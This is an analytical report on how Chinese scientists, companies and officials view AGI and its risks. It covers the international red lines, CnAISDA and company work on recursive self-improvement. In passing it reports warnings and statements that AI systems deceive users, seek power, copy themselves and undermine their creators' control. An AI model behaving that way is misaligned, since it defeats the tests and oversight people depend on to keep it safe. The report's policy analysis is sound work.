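In 2025 the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on" in China about AI's risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls that assumption silly and traces what three senior scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, have said in public over up to ten years.

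Such statements need careful reading because scientists in China generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines in public. According to the article, some may talk about AI safety partly to join a global class of far-sighted thinkers, but the talk is probably not a show for foreigners, since most of it took place in Chinese, before Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted it in English.

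Andrew Yao has given some of the starkest warnings. He is the only Turing Award winner in China, the highest honour in computer science, and runs Tsinghua University's College of AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes a speech he gave in Shanghai in 2024, in which he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, either because of the machines themselves or malicious people. He has since warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive their users. Yao also trains many of the people who build AI in China. Graduates of his undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, have gone on to some of the country's leading start-ups.

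Yi Zeng wants to build AI that resembles the human brain, hoping it would have a sense of morality. He told Henshall that his ambition was "to build a robot that can love the human species". He became more worried around 2016 and began spending more time on policy. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects his later warnings. MIRI is an American group that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, and the memo includes only encouraging statements. In 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. He proposes mandatory safety rules and closer cooperation between countries.

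Xue Lan, who was on the same panel, studies policy rather than AI itself. He heads a Tsinghua institute on the international governance of AI and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and he led the drafting of a Chinese report that describes AI safety as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it no matter who pays. In 2026 he complained that existing agreements on AI were too fragmented to work well.

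Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, has signed warnings about extinction, superintelligence and, most recently, AI-enabled attacks. His best-known proposal, shared by two other Chinese technology leaders, is that companies set aside a minimum share of their staff or funds for safety. The minimums they have suggested range from 10% to 20%.

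Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, after more than a decade at IBM in America. He thinks that work on safety has fallen behind capability, and proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which progress should follow the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. His laboratory does some of the best safety research in China, including tests for dangerous abilities. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rates his detailed plan less highly. The plan, called the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", sorts safety techniques into three levels. Some of these techniques, such as reading a model's reasoning from its internal workings, are still research goals. Since the spring of 2026 Zhou has also chaired a national group on AI safety standards. At its first meeting, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he called for "anticipating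 frontier risks in advance".

Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor and the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was already writing in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. He hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it could turn out to be an angel or a devil. He has long expected AGI in about 2045. In a 2021 paper, he and six colleagues described three sources of danger in AGI: nobody can interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine's "consciousness" may be impossible to control. The paper is confused in places, treating consciousness as a threat on one page and a research goal on another.

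Zhang Bo helped found AI research in China in 1978. He worries most about the AI that already exists, and in 2022 he said that people had lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that nobody can reliably predict or explain what neural networks do. His remedy is a "third generation" of AI that would combine the explicit knowledge of early systems with the learning of modern ones. He also recommends supervision at every stage of research and use. His warnings partly serve his business interests, as he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for securing AI systems.

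### Where they disagree

The main disagreement is about whether to slow AI development. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Huang supported the 2023 pause, but two years later he said the right response to danger was to build stronger shields, not to blunt the spear. He has also asked for as much investment in handling AI's risks as in developing it, though his own academy has produced little safety research. Zhou's rule could justify either course, because when safety is behind, progress can return to the diagonal through faster work on safety or slower work on capability. Zhou has put his effort into faster work on safety.

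They also differ over whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Zhang Bo thinks they could not, and says that such machines would need restriction and regulation. He sees the problem as inherent in intelligence, because a machine needs some freedom from its makers to think well. He also expects "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a subjective consciousness. Zeng knows of no safe method today but hopes that a brain-like machine might come to care about people. Huang gives AGI the mission of guarding and expanding human civilisation, and imagines it spreading into space while people look after the Earth.

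A government that consulted these seven could therefore get advice to ban superintelligence, to make safety keep pace with capability, or to speed up its defences. All seven think the danger is real, but only some of their proposals would slow a race.

### Who signed what

Three international statements give a rough guide to how far each scientist is prepared to go. The 2023 pause letter asked for a specific, immediate action. The *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it proposes no action. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that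 it can be safe.

| Scientist | Pause letter (2023) | Extinction statement (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | – | – | Signed |
| Yi Zeng | Signed | Signed | – |
| Xue Lan | – | – | – |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | – | Signed | Signed |
| Huang Tiejun | Signed | – | – |
| Zhou Bowen | – | – | – |
| Zhang Bo | – | – | – |

A dash means that news reports and lists of prominent signatories do not mention the person. They may still have signed, because two of the three documents have tens of thousands of names. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories of the 2025 statement.

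TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua alongside Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory of the statement on extinction risk, and the Center for AI Safety's own list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Entrepreneurs and academics from mainland China and Hong Kong signed the pause letter, though not always because they feared AGI. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reports their reasons. One, named Zhang, wanted better coordination between large companies but did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong was thinking about homework and examinations, and his university planned to ask students not to use ChatGPT for a semester.

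### The International Dialogues and their red lines

In October 2023 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western experts, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. In a statement from the first meeting, included in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, participants asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That is well above the 10% to 20% that Zhang Ya-Qin and others have suggested in China.

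At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** copying or improving itself without human approval and help.
- **Power seeking:** acting to gain undue power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development:** making it much easier for people to design weapons of mass destruction.
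- **Cyberattacks:** carrying out seriously damaging attacks by itself.
- **Deception:** misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

The line against deception protects the others, because a safety test is worthless if the system can fool the people running it. The line against self-improvement is narrower than it sounds, because a company could hand most of its AI research to machines without crossing it, as long as people approved and assisted each step. Recursive self-improvement might therefore go a long way before anybody clearly broke the rule.

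The lines have no legal force. Huang, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, all signed the Beijing statement. So did the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, though in a personal capacity. Some Chinese researchers have worked on measuring the dangers the lines describe. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions a Chinese paper that quantifies the risk of AI agents copying themselves, and Tianjin University has built a test for power seeking.

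Later dialogues took place in Venice, Shanghai and London. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zhou signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025. According to *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, it says that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. At the London meeting in 2026, participants focused on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their forecast that, within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have access to some cyberattack abilities that only states possess, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. The declaration lists loss of control among the broader challenges to come. Governments may find it easier to act on misuse, since none of them wants terrorists to have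 such abilities, whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

### How the scientists founded CnAISDA

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park that China attended. Several Chinese experts then wanted China to have one too. In June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Chinese panelists welcomed it. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. The leadership didn't say which risks it had in mind, but supporters of an institute could now cite its decision.

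For several months, different groups seemed to be competing to serve as China's AI safety institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024, Zeng showed the United Nations a slide about a Chinese network for AI safety. The government ended up with a coalition that included several of the competitors, so it didn't have to choose one winner. Singer and colleagues trace this history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

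The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) first appeared in public at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Xue introduced it and Yao gave the keynote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and research bodies under the industry ministry. Tsinghua provides its address and telephone number.

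The association's founders had won official support but little power. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 people and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test AI models itself, although several of its members did, and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues think its main job was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it more because it wanted to take part in global discussions than because it feared a catastrophe. Even the association's name varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

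### Whether they speak for the field

People who study China's famous AI professors largely accept that a handful of them cannot represent tens of thousands of Chinese AI researchers. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as a minority position within Chinese AI policy, and Concordia AI calls the group of experts who agreed on the red lines "small but influential". Even institutions close to the state have no consensus. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report co-led by Zeng, which warns of risks to "even human survival", and a state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority.

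Company laboratories may care even less about safety. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with regulations rather than a research priority of their own.

The scientists may be less isolated in seeing a danger than the objection suggests. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68% of respondents saw an existential risk in strong AI, as did 72% of those with scientific honours. The sample was self-selected, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to receive a questionnaire from Zeng. But the honoured scientists favoured developing strong AI by almost four to one, so as a group they were not opposed to it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin differ from them more in what they would do about the danger than in whether they see it. Even that difference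 is smaller than it looks, because someone can want superintelligence and also want to ban it until it is safe.

Research on the safety of advanced AI was a small but growing field in China. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the subject in the six months to May 2024, up from about six a month in the seven months before. The authors were mostly in universities, and only 11 research groups met Concordia AI's standard of at least three such papers from one senior researcher in about a year.

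The scientists also have influence regardless of how many colleagues agree with them. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has written Yao a public letter of praise, and Zeng sits on a national committee for AI governance. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote in two party newspapers in late 2023 about the possibility of AGI leading to human extinction. A few eminent people are enough to show that Chinese leaders have heard the warnings from scientists they respect, but they are much weaker evidence of how an engineer at a Chinese AI company would behave in a race.

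### Two meanings of "safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official documents about AI it often refers to political control of what a chatbot writes. The China Media Project, a research group, examined a 2025 standard from China's internet regulator. The standard lists 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One of the bodies that drafted the standard also helped write sample questions, which treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the group asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes to preserve Uyghur culture, two praised the government's efforts instead of answering.

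Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety contributed to this standard, so a foreign reader could easily mistake a promise about censorship for one about preventing catastrophe. This is still a problem. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements as increasingly common in Chinese technical standards for AI. The Asia Society reported that summer that regulators were still concerned mainly with content and were unlikely to give proposals about loss of control much support.

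The scientists' own warnings are much harder to explain in this way. Yao warned of a species that could eliminate humanity, and the Beijing red lines are about weapons, cyberattacks and machines that copy themselves. A chatbot could repeat every official slogan and still cross all five red lines. Some Chinese tests cover both kinds of safety. A benchmark from a government-backed industry alliance mostly covers content and data security, but it also tests for "anti-humanity tendencies". Regulators have started to mention such dangers too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in September 2026 that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

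The ambiguity weakens the survey evidence more. Some of the 91% of respondents who supported a mandatory framework for "ethics, safety and governance" may have been thinking of fraud, privacy or forbidden topics, as may some of the 85% of students who wanted the government to regulate AI. The questions about existential risk are not ambiguous in this way. Most of Zeng and Sun's respondents (68%) saw such a risk, but only 17% of the students were worried that AI could threaten the human race.

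## Chinese AI companies and the aim of building AGI

None of those seven scientists runs a company that builds China's leading AI models. The main companies that do are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and the heads of all four have said that they want AGI. They differ over what building it will take. They also have investors to impress, and wanting AGI doesn't mean racing to build it out of fear of a rival.

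### What the founders say they want

By early 2025, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had said "Our destination is AGI", a remark quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. He explained his thinking at much greater length in a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026, and an unofficial transcript leaked in July. Momentum Works published a translation of some of the questions and answers as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, and warned that Liang had not confirmed them.

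Other reporting supports the gist. A source told the South China Morning Post in June, before the leak, that Liang had repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI at the meeting (*How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*). Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but its *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that he suspended a second funding round partly out of frustration at the reports about his comments. His commitment to AGI is therefore well attested, though the exact wording of any one answer is less certain.

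According to the transcript, DeepSeek wants each new model to be useful to DeepSeek first, because a model that speeds up the company's own research will help it build the next one sooner. Liang called this the fastest route to AGI. He was "quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI", and said that the models already helped a great deal, though only alongside people. He said they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge as people do, and that nobody had found a method that worked. When an investor asked whether AGI would arrive gradually, he answered that the process "has no critical point, but it is non-linear", since AI can accelerate AI research. He thus expects a form of recursive self-improvement. He also saw no limit to what larger language models could do.

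Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the funding round, some 40% of the total. This suggests he meant what he told investors about AGI, though investors like to hear about AGI and his speech might have been salesmanship. He also told them that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has given a more commercial reason. Early in 2025 he called AGI the company's ultimate goal and pointed out that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry. In a speech that September, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he said that AGI appeared inevitable and was only a step towards superintelligence, which he expected to emerge in three stages. AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf,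 and finally improves itself. He said the world was in the second stage. The third would require AI to collect raw data from the physical world instead of relying on human summaries, and then to improve its own training methods and design.

A year later, Alibaba reported that it had started. *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) carries the company's announcement that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent a month in fully automated runs, checking data, doing experiments and diagnosing errors. After 33 cycles, the updated model's score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had risen from 40 to 45. Wu told the same conference that machines did less than 3% as much thinking as people but might one day do 1,000 times as much. He used the comparison to justify a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Alibaba rents out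 computing power, so it would profit from greater demand for it whether or not the result was AGI.

Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu. In July 2026 he told employees about a plan for AGI research called "Touch High", according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In September he announced that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop" already existed. In two weeks, one of Zhipu's models had rewritten parts of the software that serves it to users and tripled the amount of work the system could handle.

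iFeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) explains what made this possible. Zhipu's agents rarely got stuck because they could not write code. More often they could not tell why a change had made things worse. A test that took hours might report that output had fallen by 20%, without showing which part was at fault. Tang's team therefore gave the agents quick, cheap checks on individual pieces of the system. In one case an agent traced a delay through code in two programming languages, and cut the share of time lost to moving data from over 30% to under 1%. People still set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every high-risk change.

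This loop made the model cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Zhipu hopes that further self-improvement will also make its models more intelligent. It had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60% of it for recursive self-improvement. It plans to train its next model in environments built by the current one, on data that models generate and check, with people inspecting samples. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November, Tang was describing self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

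Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Moonshot is also investing heavily in AI agents that write software, which is where American companies expect self-improvement to begin.

Tencent's ambitions are harder to judge. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI, and in January 2026 he spoke alongside Tang and Yang at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit described in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. His background and that appearance are weaker evidence of Tencent's aims than a founder's pledge. Tencent has put money into DeepSeek and has worked more than most Chinese companies on world models, which predict how the world will change after an action.

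Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said by early 2025 that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. But talk of AI that improves itself has spread well beyond the companies founded to build AGI. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the AI model team at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, told an audience of officials and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan called "The Last AI Built by Humans", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

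### What 通用人工智能 means

The government's aims are harder to establish than the founders', partly because the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is ambiguous. *Tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so the phrase can describe any AI system that does many different tasks, including an ordinary chatbot. An English translator has to choose between the two meanings, and the choice can make a plan for useful software read as a plan for a machine as intelligent as a person.

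The State Council's 2017 plan for AI already used the Chinese term for AGI, listing mathematical models and theory for it among its research topics. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats this as the start of an official pursuit of AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks the term could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" at the time. ChinaTalk's account of Beijing's priorities supports her, since they were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

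In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. Some foreign readers took this as a commitment to AGI, but a couple of months later an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* referred to the Politburo meeting and contrasted "specialised" AI with AI that can do multiple tasks. The industry ministry then made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects it described were to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, far too few to compete with the leading American companies.

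The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is the strongest evidence that the meaning has shifted. It calls for the country to "explore pathways toward" 通用人工智能, and in the next sentence promotes "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) together with models for particular industries. Qian argues that the plan treats these as separate tracks, so 通用人工智能 can no longer mean general-purpose AI. Hundreds of millions of people also already had general-purpose AI on their phones, so it would be strange for the plan to call for exploring pathways to it.

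Specialists who read the plan that month still disagreed about the phrase. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the writer Johanna Costigan translated it as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute took it to mean AGI. The neighbouring sentence also gives Costigan some support, because *tongyong* plainly means "general-purpose" there. Qian's reading is more natural overall, but even on that reading the plan calls only for exploration and sets no date or budget for AGI. The government's work report for 2026, which covers a single year, left the phrase out. Costigan concludes that officials see AGI as worth researching but are not staking the country's future on it, and her conclusion holds under either translation.

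### Intelligence that needs a body

Many senior Chinese scientists doubt that making language models larger will be enough to reach AGI. The main alternative in China is embodied AI, in which a system learns by acting in the world through a body and seeing what happens.

Zhu Song-Chun is the sharpest critic of language models among them. He taught in the United States for many years before becoming head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose Chinese name contains the same ambiguous phrase. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects his objections. He thinks language models cannot be interpreted, may leak data, and cannot reason about causes or mathematics. He compares China's achievements with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon, because climbing brings you closer but can never get you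 there.

The complaint about mathematics looks much weaker now. In 2025, months after Hannas and colleagues published it, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have improved greatly since. Zhu's broader point is harder to refute because it concerns what a system understands rather than how well it does on tests.

Zhu's alternative is Tong Tong, a simulated child. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, she began with a table of toys, then learned to move around a room, and was later given an apartment, parents, grandparents and a younger brother. She now lives in a simulated town, where she does chores and follows up clues. Zhu calls her the first AGI agent. He says that most people in companies who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the term to raise money.

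Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described how this kind of learning could become self-improvement. Qian quotes him as saying that first "you build a brain", which can use language, interpret images and predict what will happen in the world. Then the brain gets hands and feet. A robot might predict that a cup will slide when pushed, but see it tip over instead. It uses the difference between the prediction and the result to correct its model, then keeps repeating this process.

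Supporters disagree about how physical interaction fits into the development of AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory see it as the last step, after language models and software agents. Andrew Yao considers embodied AI crucial but expects large models to remain its foundation. Liang expects higher intelligence to come before robotics. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told investors that world models were "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence, and that AI that had learned to improve itself would then solve robotics.

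Anyone who thinks that AGI needs a body should expect it to arrive more slowly, because robots have to be manufactured and tested in real time, while a software company can copy a program thousands of times and test every copy overnight. Alibaba's 33 cycles in a month come to about one a day. If each cycle made a system 1% better, the system would be 39% better after 33 cycles. If a cycle required three months of work with robots, the same 1% steps would add up to only about 4% in a year. Simulated bodies like Tong Tong's can learn faster, but supporters of embodied AI value the real world because simulations leave so much out.

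These expectations also affect how dangerous it seems to come second. A rival's small lead might become permanent if software can improve itself within months. But if each improvement needs factories and robots, a country that falls behind has time to catch up, and people have more time to notice when something goes wrong.

This is not a settled Chinese view of AGI. Hannas and colleagues found 63 relevant Chinese papers and highlighted 24 that discussed the shortcomings of language models. This shows that the doubts exist, but not how widespread they are. They also note that Western scientists make similar criticisms. Writing in 2026, Qian herself found no consensus among Chinese companies and suspected that a shortage of chips helped make the physical route attractive. The self-improvement that Alibaba and Zhipu later announced, in September 2026, takes place in software, as it does at American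 companies. Companies may believe that AGI will eventually need a body and still automate as much of their research as they can without one.

### The dispute over whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, are among those who emphasise China's interest in practical uses of AI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, from September 2025, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies compete over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars, phones and robots. The companies also give away many of their models. The article describes a general lack of interest in AGI as a turning point in history, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions.

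ChinaTalk staged the dispute as a debate in early 2025 and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. Several of the sceptics' arguments were good when they made them but no longer hold:

| Evidence that China was not racing | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek was the only Chinese company seriously pursuing AGI | Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have also named AGI as their aim |
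| Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion | DeepSeek's first funding round valued it at about $50 billion, and Zhipu raised about $4.7 billion in a single round |
| Nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 AI chips | Zhipu serves its models from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips |
| Companies automated their research without mentioning recursive self-improvement | Alibaba and Zhipu report progress on it by name |
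| American companies spent far more on computing | Still true |
| The government gave priority to using AI across the economy | Still true |

Zhipu uses its cluster to answer users' requests, while the sceptic's claim about chips concerned the huge American clusters built for AGI, so Zhipu's cluster doesn't quite contradict it. American companies also still spend far more. Alibaba's plan came to about $52 billion over three years, and in early 2025 it was the largest investment in AI infrastructure by any private Chinese company. By Brookings' count, the four biggest American spenders had announced about $650 billion for 2026 alone.

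The Jamestown Foundation makes the boldest case on the other side, calling AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party. Its evidence includes the founding of Zhu's institute in 2020 with state support, a 2023 Beijing city policy on "exploring new paths" to AGI, and a Shanghai programme from April 2025 that divides the subject into subfields. The foundation also points out that putting AI into factories earns money and political support that can help sustain frontier research, so a government that is enthusiastic about practical uses may still be interested in AGI.

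But much of the case depends on always translating the ambiguous phrase as AGI. One example is a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general artificial intelligence", which attracted more than 120 businesses and may have had little to do with machines as intelligent as people. The Jamestown Foundation also treats the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 as central to its case. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that the plan did not cite AGI as the force behind the changes it described, and paid relatively little attention to frontier AI. The analysis also uses Wu's speech as evidence of what the party-state believes, although Wu runs a private company that sells cloud services.

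Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking Chinese firms more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believed. He cited what DeepSeek, Moonshot and other laboratories had said on calls with investors. Later events have made his view look less unusual.

Qian, whose argument doesn't depend on anybody mentioning AGI, advises watching what Chinese companies can do instead of what they call it. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax, which its peers saw as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute had reported in September 2025 that its system discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", so foreign analysts who searched for it would have missed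 work that an American laboratory might see as a step towards AGI. As Qian accepts, however, these examples are poor evidence of a desire for AGI, because any software company would like its code written faster.

She also finds signs that researchers' ideas about AGI are reaching senior officials. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Parts of the new Five-Year Plan closely resemble what Zhou Bowen and Zhang Ya-Qin had said in earlier speeches about the path to AGI. Scientists who want to work on AGI also describe their research in terms of the government's economic goals. This makes official support hard to interpret, since a ministry may fund a robotics laboratory to make up for a shrinking workforce while the laboratory's director hopes to build AGI.

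Most of this disagreement arises because some people are describing the companies and others the government. The companies' ambitions have clearly grown, and the sceptics underestimated them. The sceptics are still mostly right about the government. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi Jinping sees AI as something that will help a huge number of industries, whereas Americans fit every development into a story about AGI. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, up from six in the previous one, but these are evidence of interest in AI as a whole, not in AGI specifically.

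There is less evidence that fear of America is making Chinese companies hurry towards AGI. Liang assumed that the United States would keep its lead for now. According to ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes, DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and can spend at least half their time on projects they choose, and Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". The government sounds more competitive in its plan, which refers to "fierce international competition" and seizing the initiative. If the government came to share the American belief that the first country to build AGI would win everything, it could put far more pressure on companies that already want to build it.

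### Superintelligence and borrowed safety work

A more limited claim is that Chinese companies want AGI but do not take superintelligence seriously. Afra's column *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* gives this some support. After five weeks in China in August and September 2025, she described a "faith gap", in which technologists constantly used the word AGI without believing in it, and company heads rarely discussed machines that would surpass people. She wrote the column because Wu had just discussed such machines. Her editors at ChinaTalk thought he seemed sincere, but suspected that the rise in Alibaba's share price explained more than his beliefs did.

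The claim is now wrong about the companies' aims, at least for their best-known leaders. Wu says that AI is heading toward superintelligence, and Tang has said that Zhipu's research includes both superintelligence and "superalignment", the problem of keeping such a system in line with human wishes. Liang expects AI to go beyond what people already know.

The claim is more accurate about their fears. In his 2025 speech, Wu promised new medicines, clean energy and interstellar travel. He said of living alongside a superior intelligence that "we are optimistic about the future", and described agents and robots working around the clock in every household, factory and company. He did not mention any danger from superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk, Liang never raised the dangers of AGI in four hours with investors. Founders wouldn't be expected to dwell on dangers in an investor meeting,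 so his silence doesn't prove that he sees none. Tang is an exception, since he warned about human oversight while spending about 20 billion yuan on the technology.

Another reason for the lack of alarm, according to Chorzempa, is that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. This makes sense for a follower. If OpenAI or Anthropic encounters a dangerous behaviour first and publishes a remedy, a Chinese company whose models are some months behind can adopt it before facing the same problem, and spend the money it saves on making its models stronger.

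The plan works only while Chinese companies stay behind and American ones share what they learn. A follower that catches up will face new dangers at the same time as the leader, with less practice in handling them. American companies may also keep some methods secret, for commercial reasons or because the methods would help an attacker. Even a published technique must be applied to each model, because a test that found no deception in an American model doesn't guarantee the same of a Chinese model trained differently. Zhipu could copy an American method for reviewing what its agents do, but only its own engineers can check the environments in which its next model will learn.

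## American researchers in companies and universities

Some of the people most afraid of AGI are at the American companies whose safety work Chinese laboratories hope to borrow. Many researchers at these companies think AI could soon take over AI research and might kill everybody, yet they continue to build it. Researchers at American universities are more likely to doubt that either will happen. In September 2026, a resignation at Anthropic started a public argument over whether to slow AI development. Company heads, investors and President Trump joined in.

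### Company researchers and academics in private

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compare the two groups most closely in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and kept their names secret. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

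Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would worsen other dangers or bring them on sooner. In 17 interviews, people worried that regulators and institutions could not keep up. Six interviewees feared that the first company or country to automate its research would get so far ahead that nobody could catch it.

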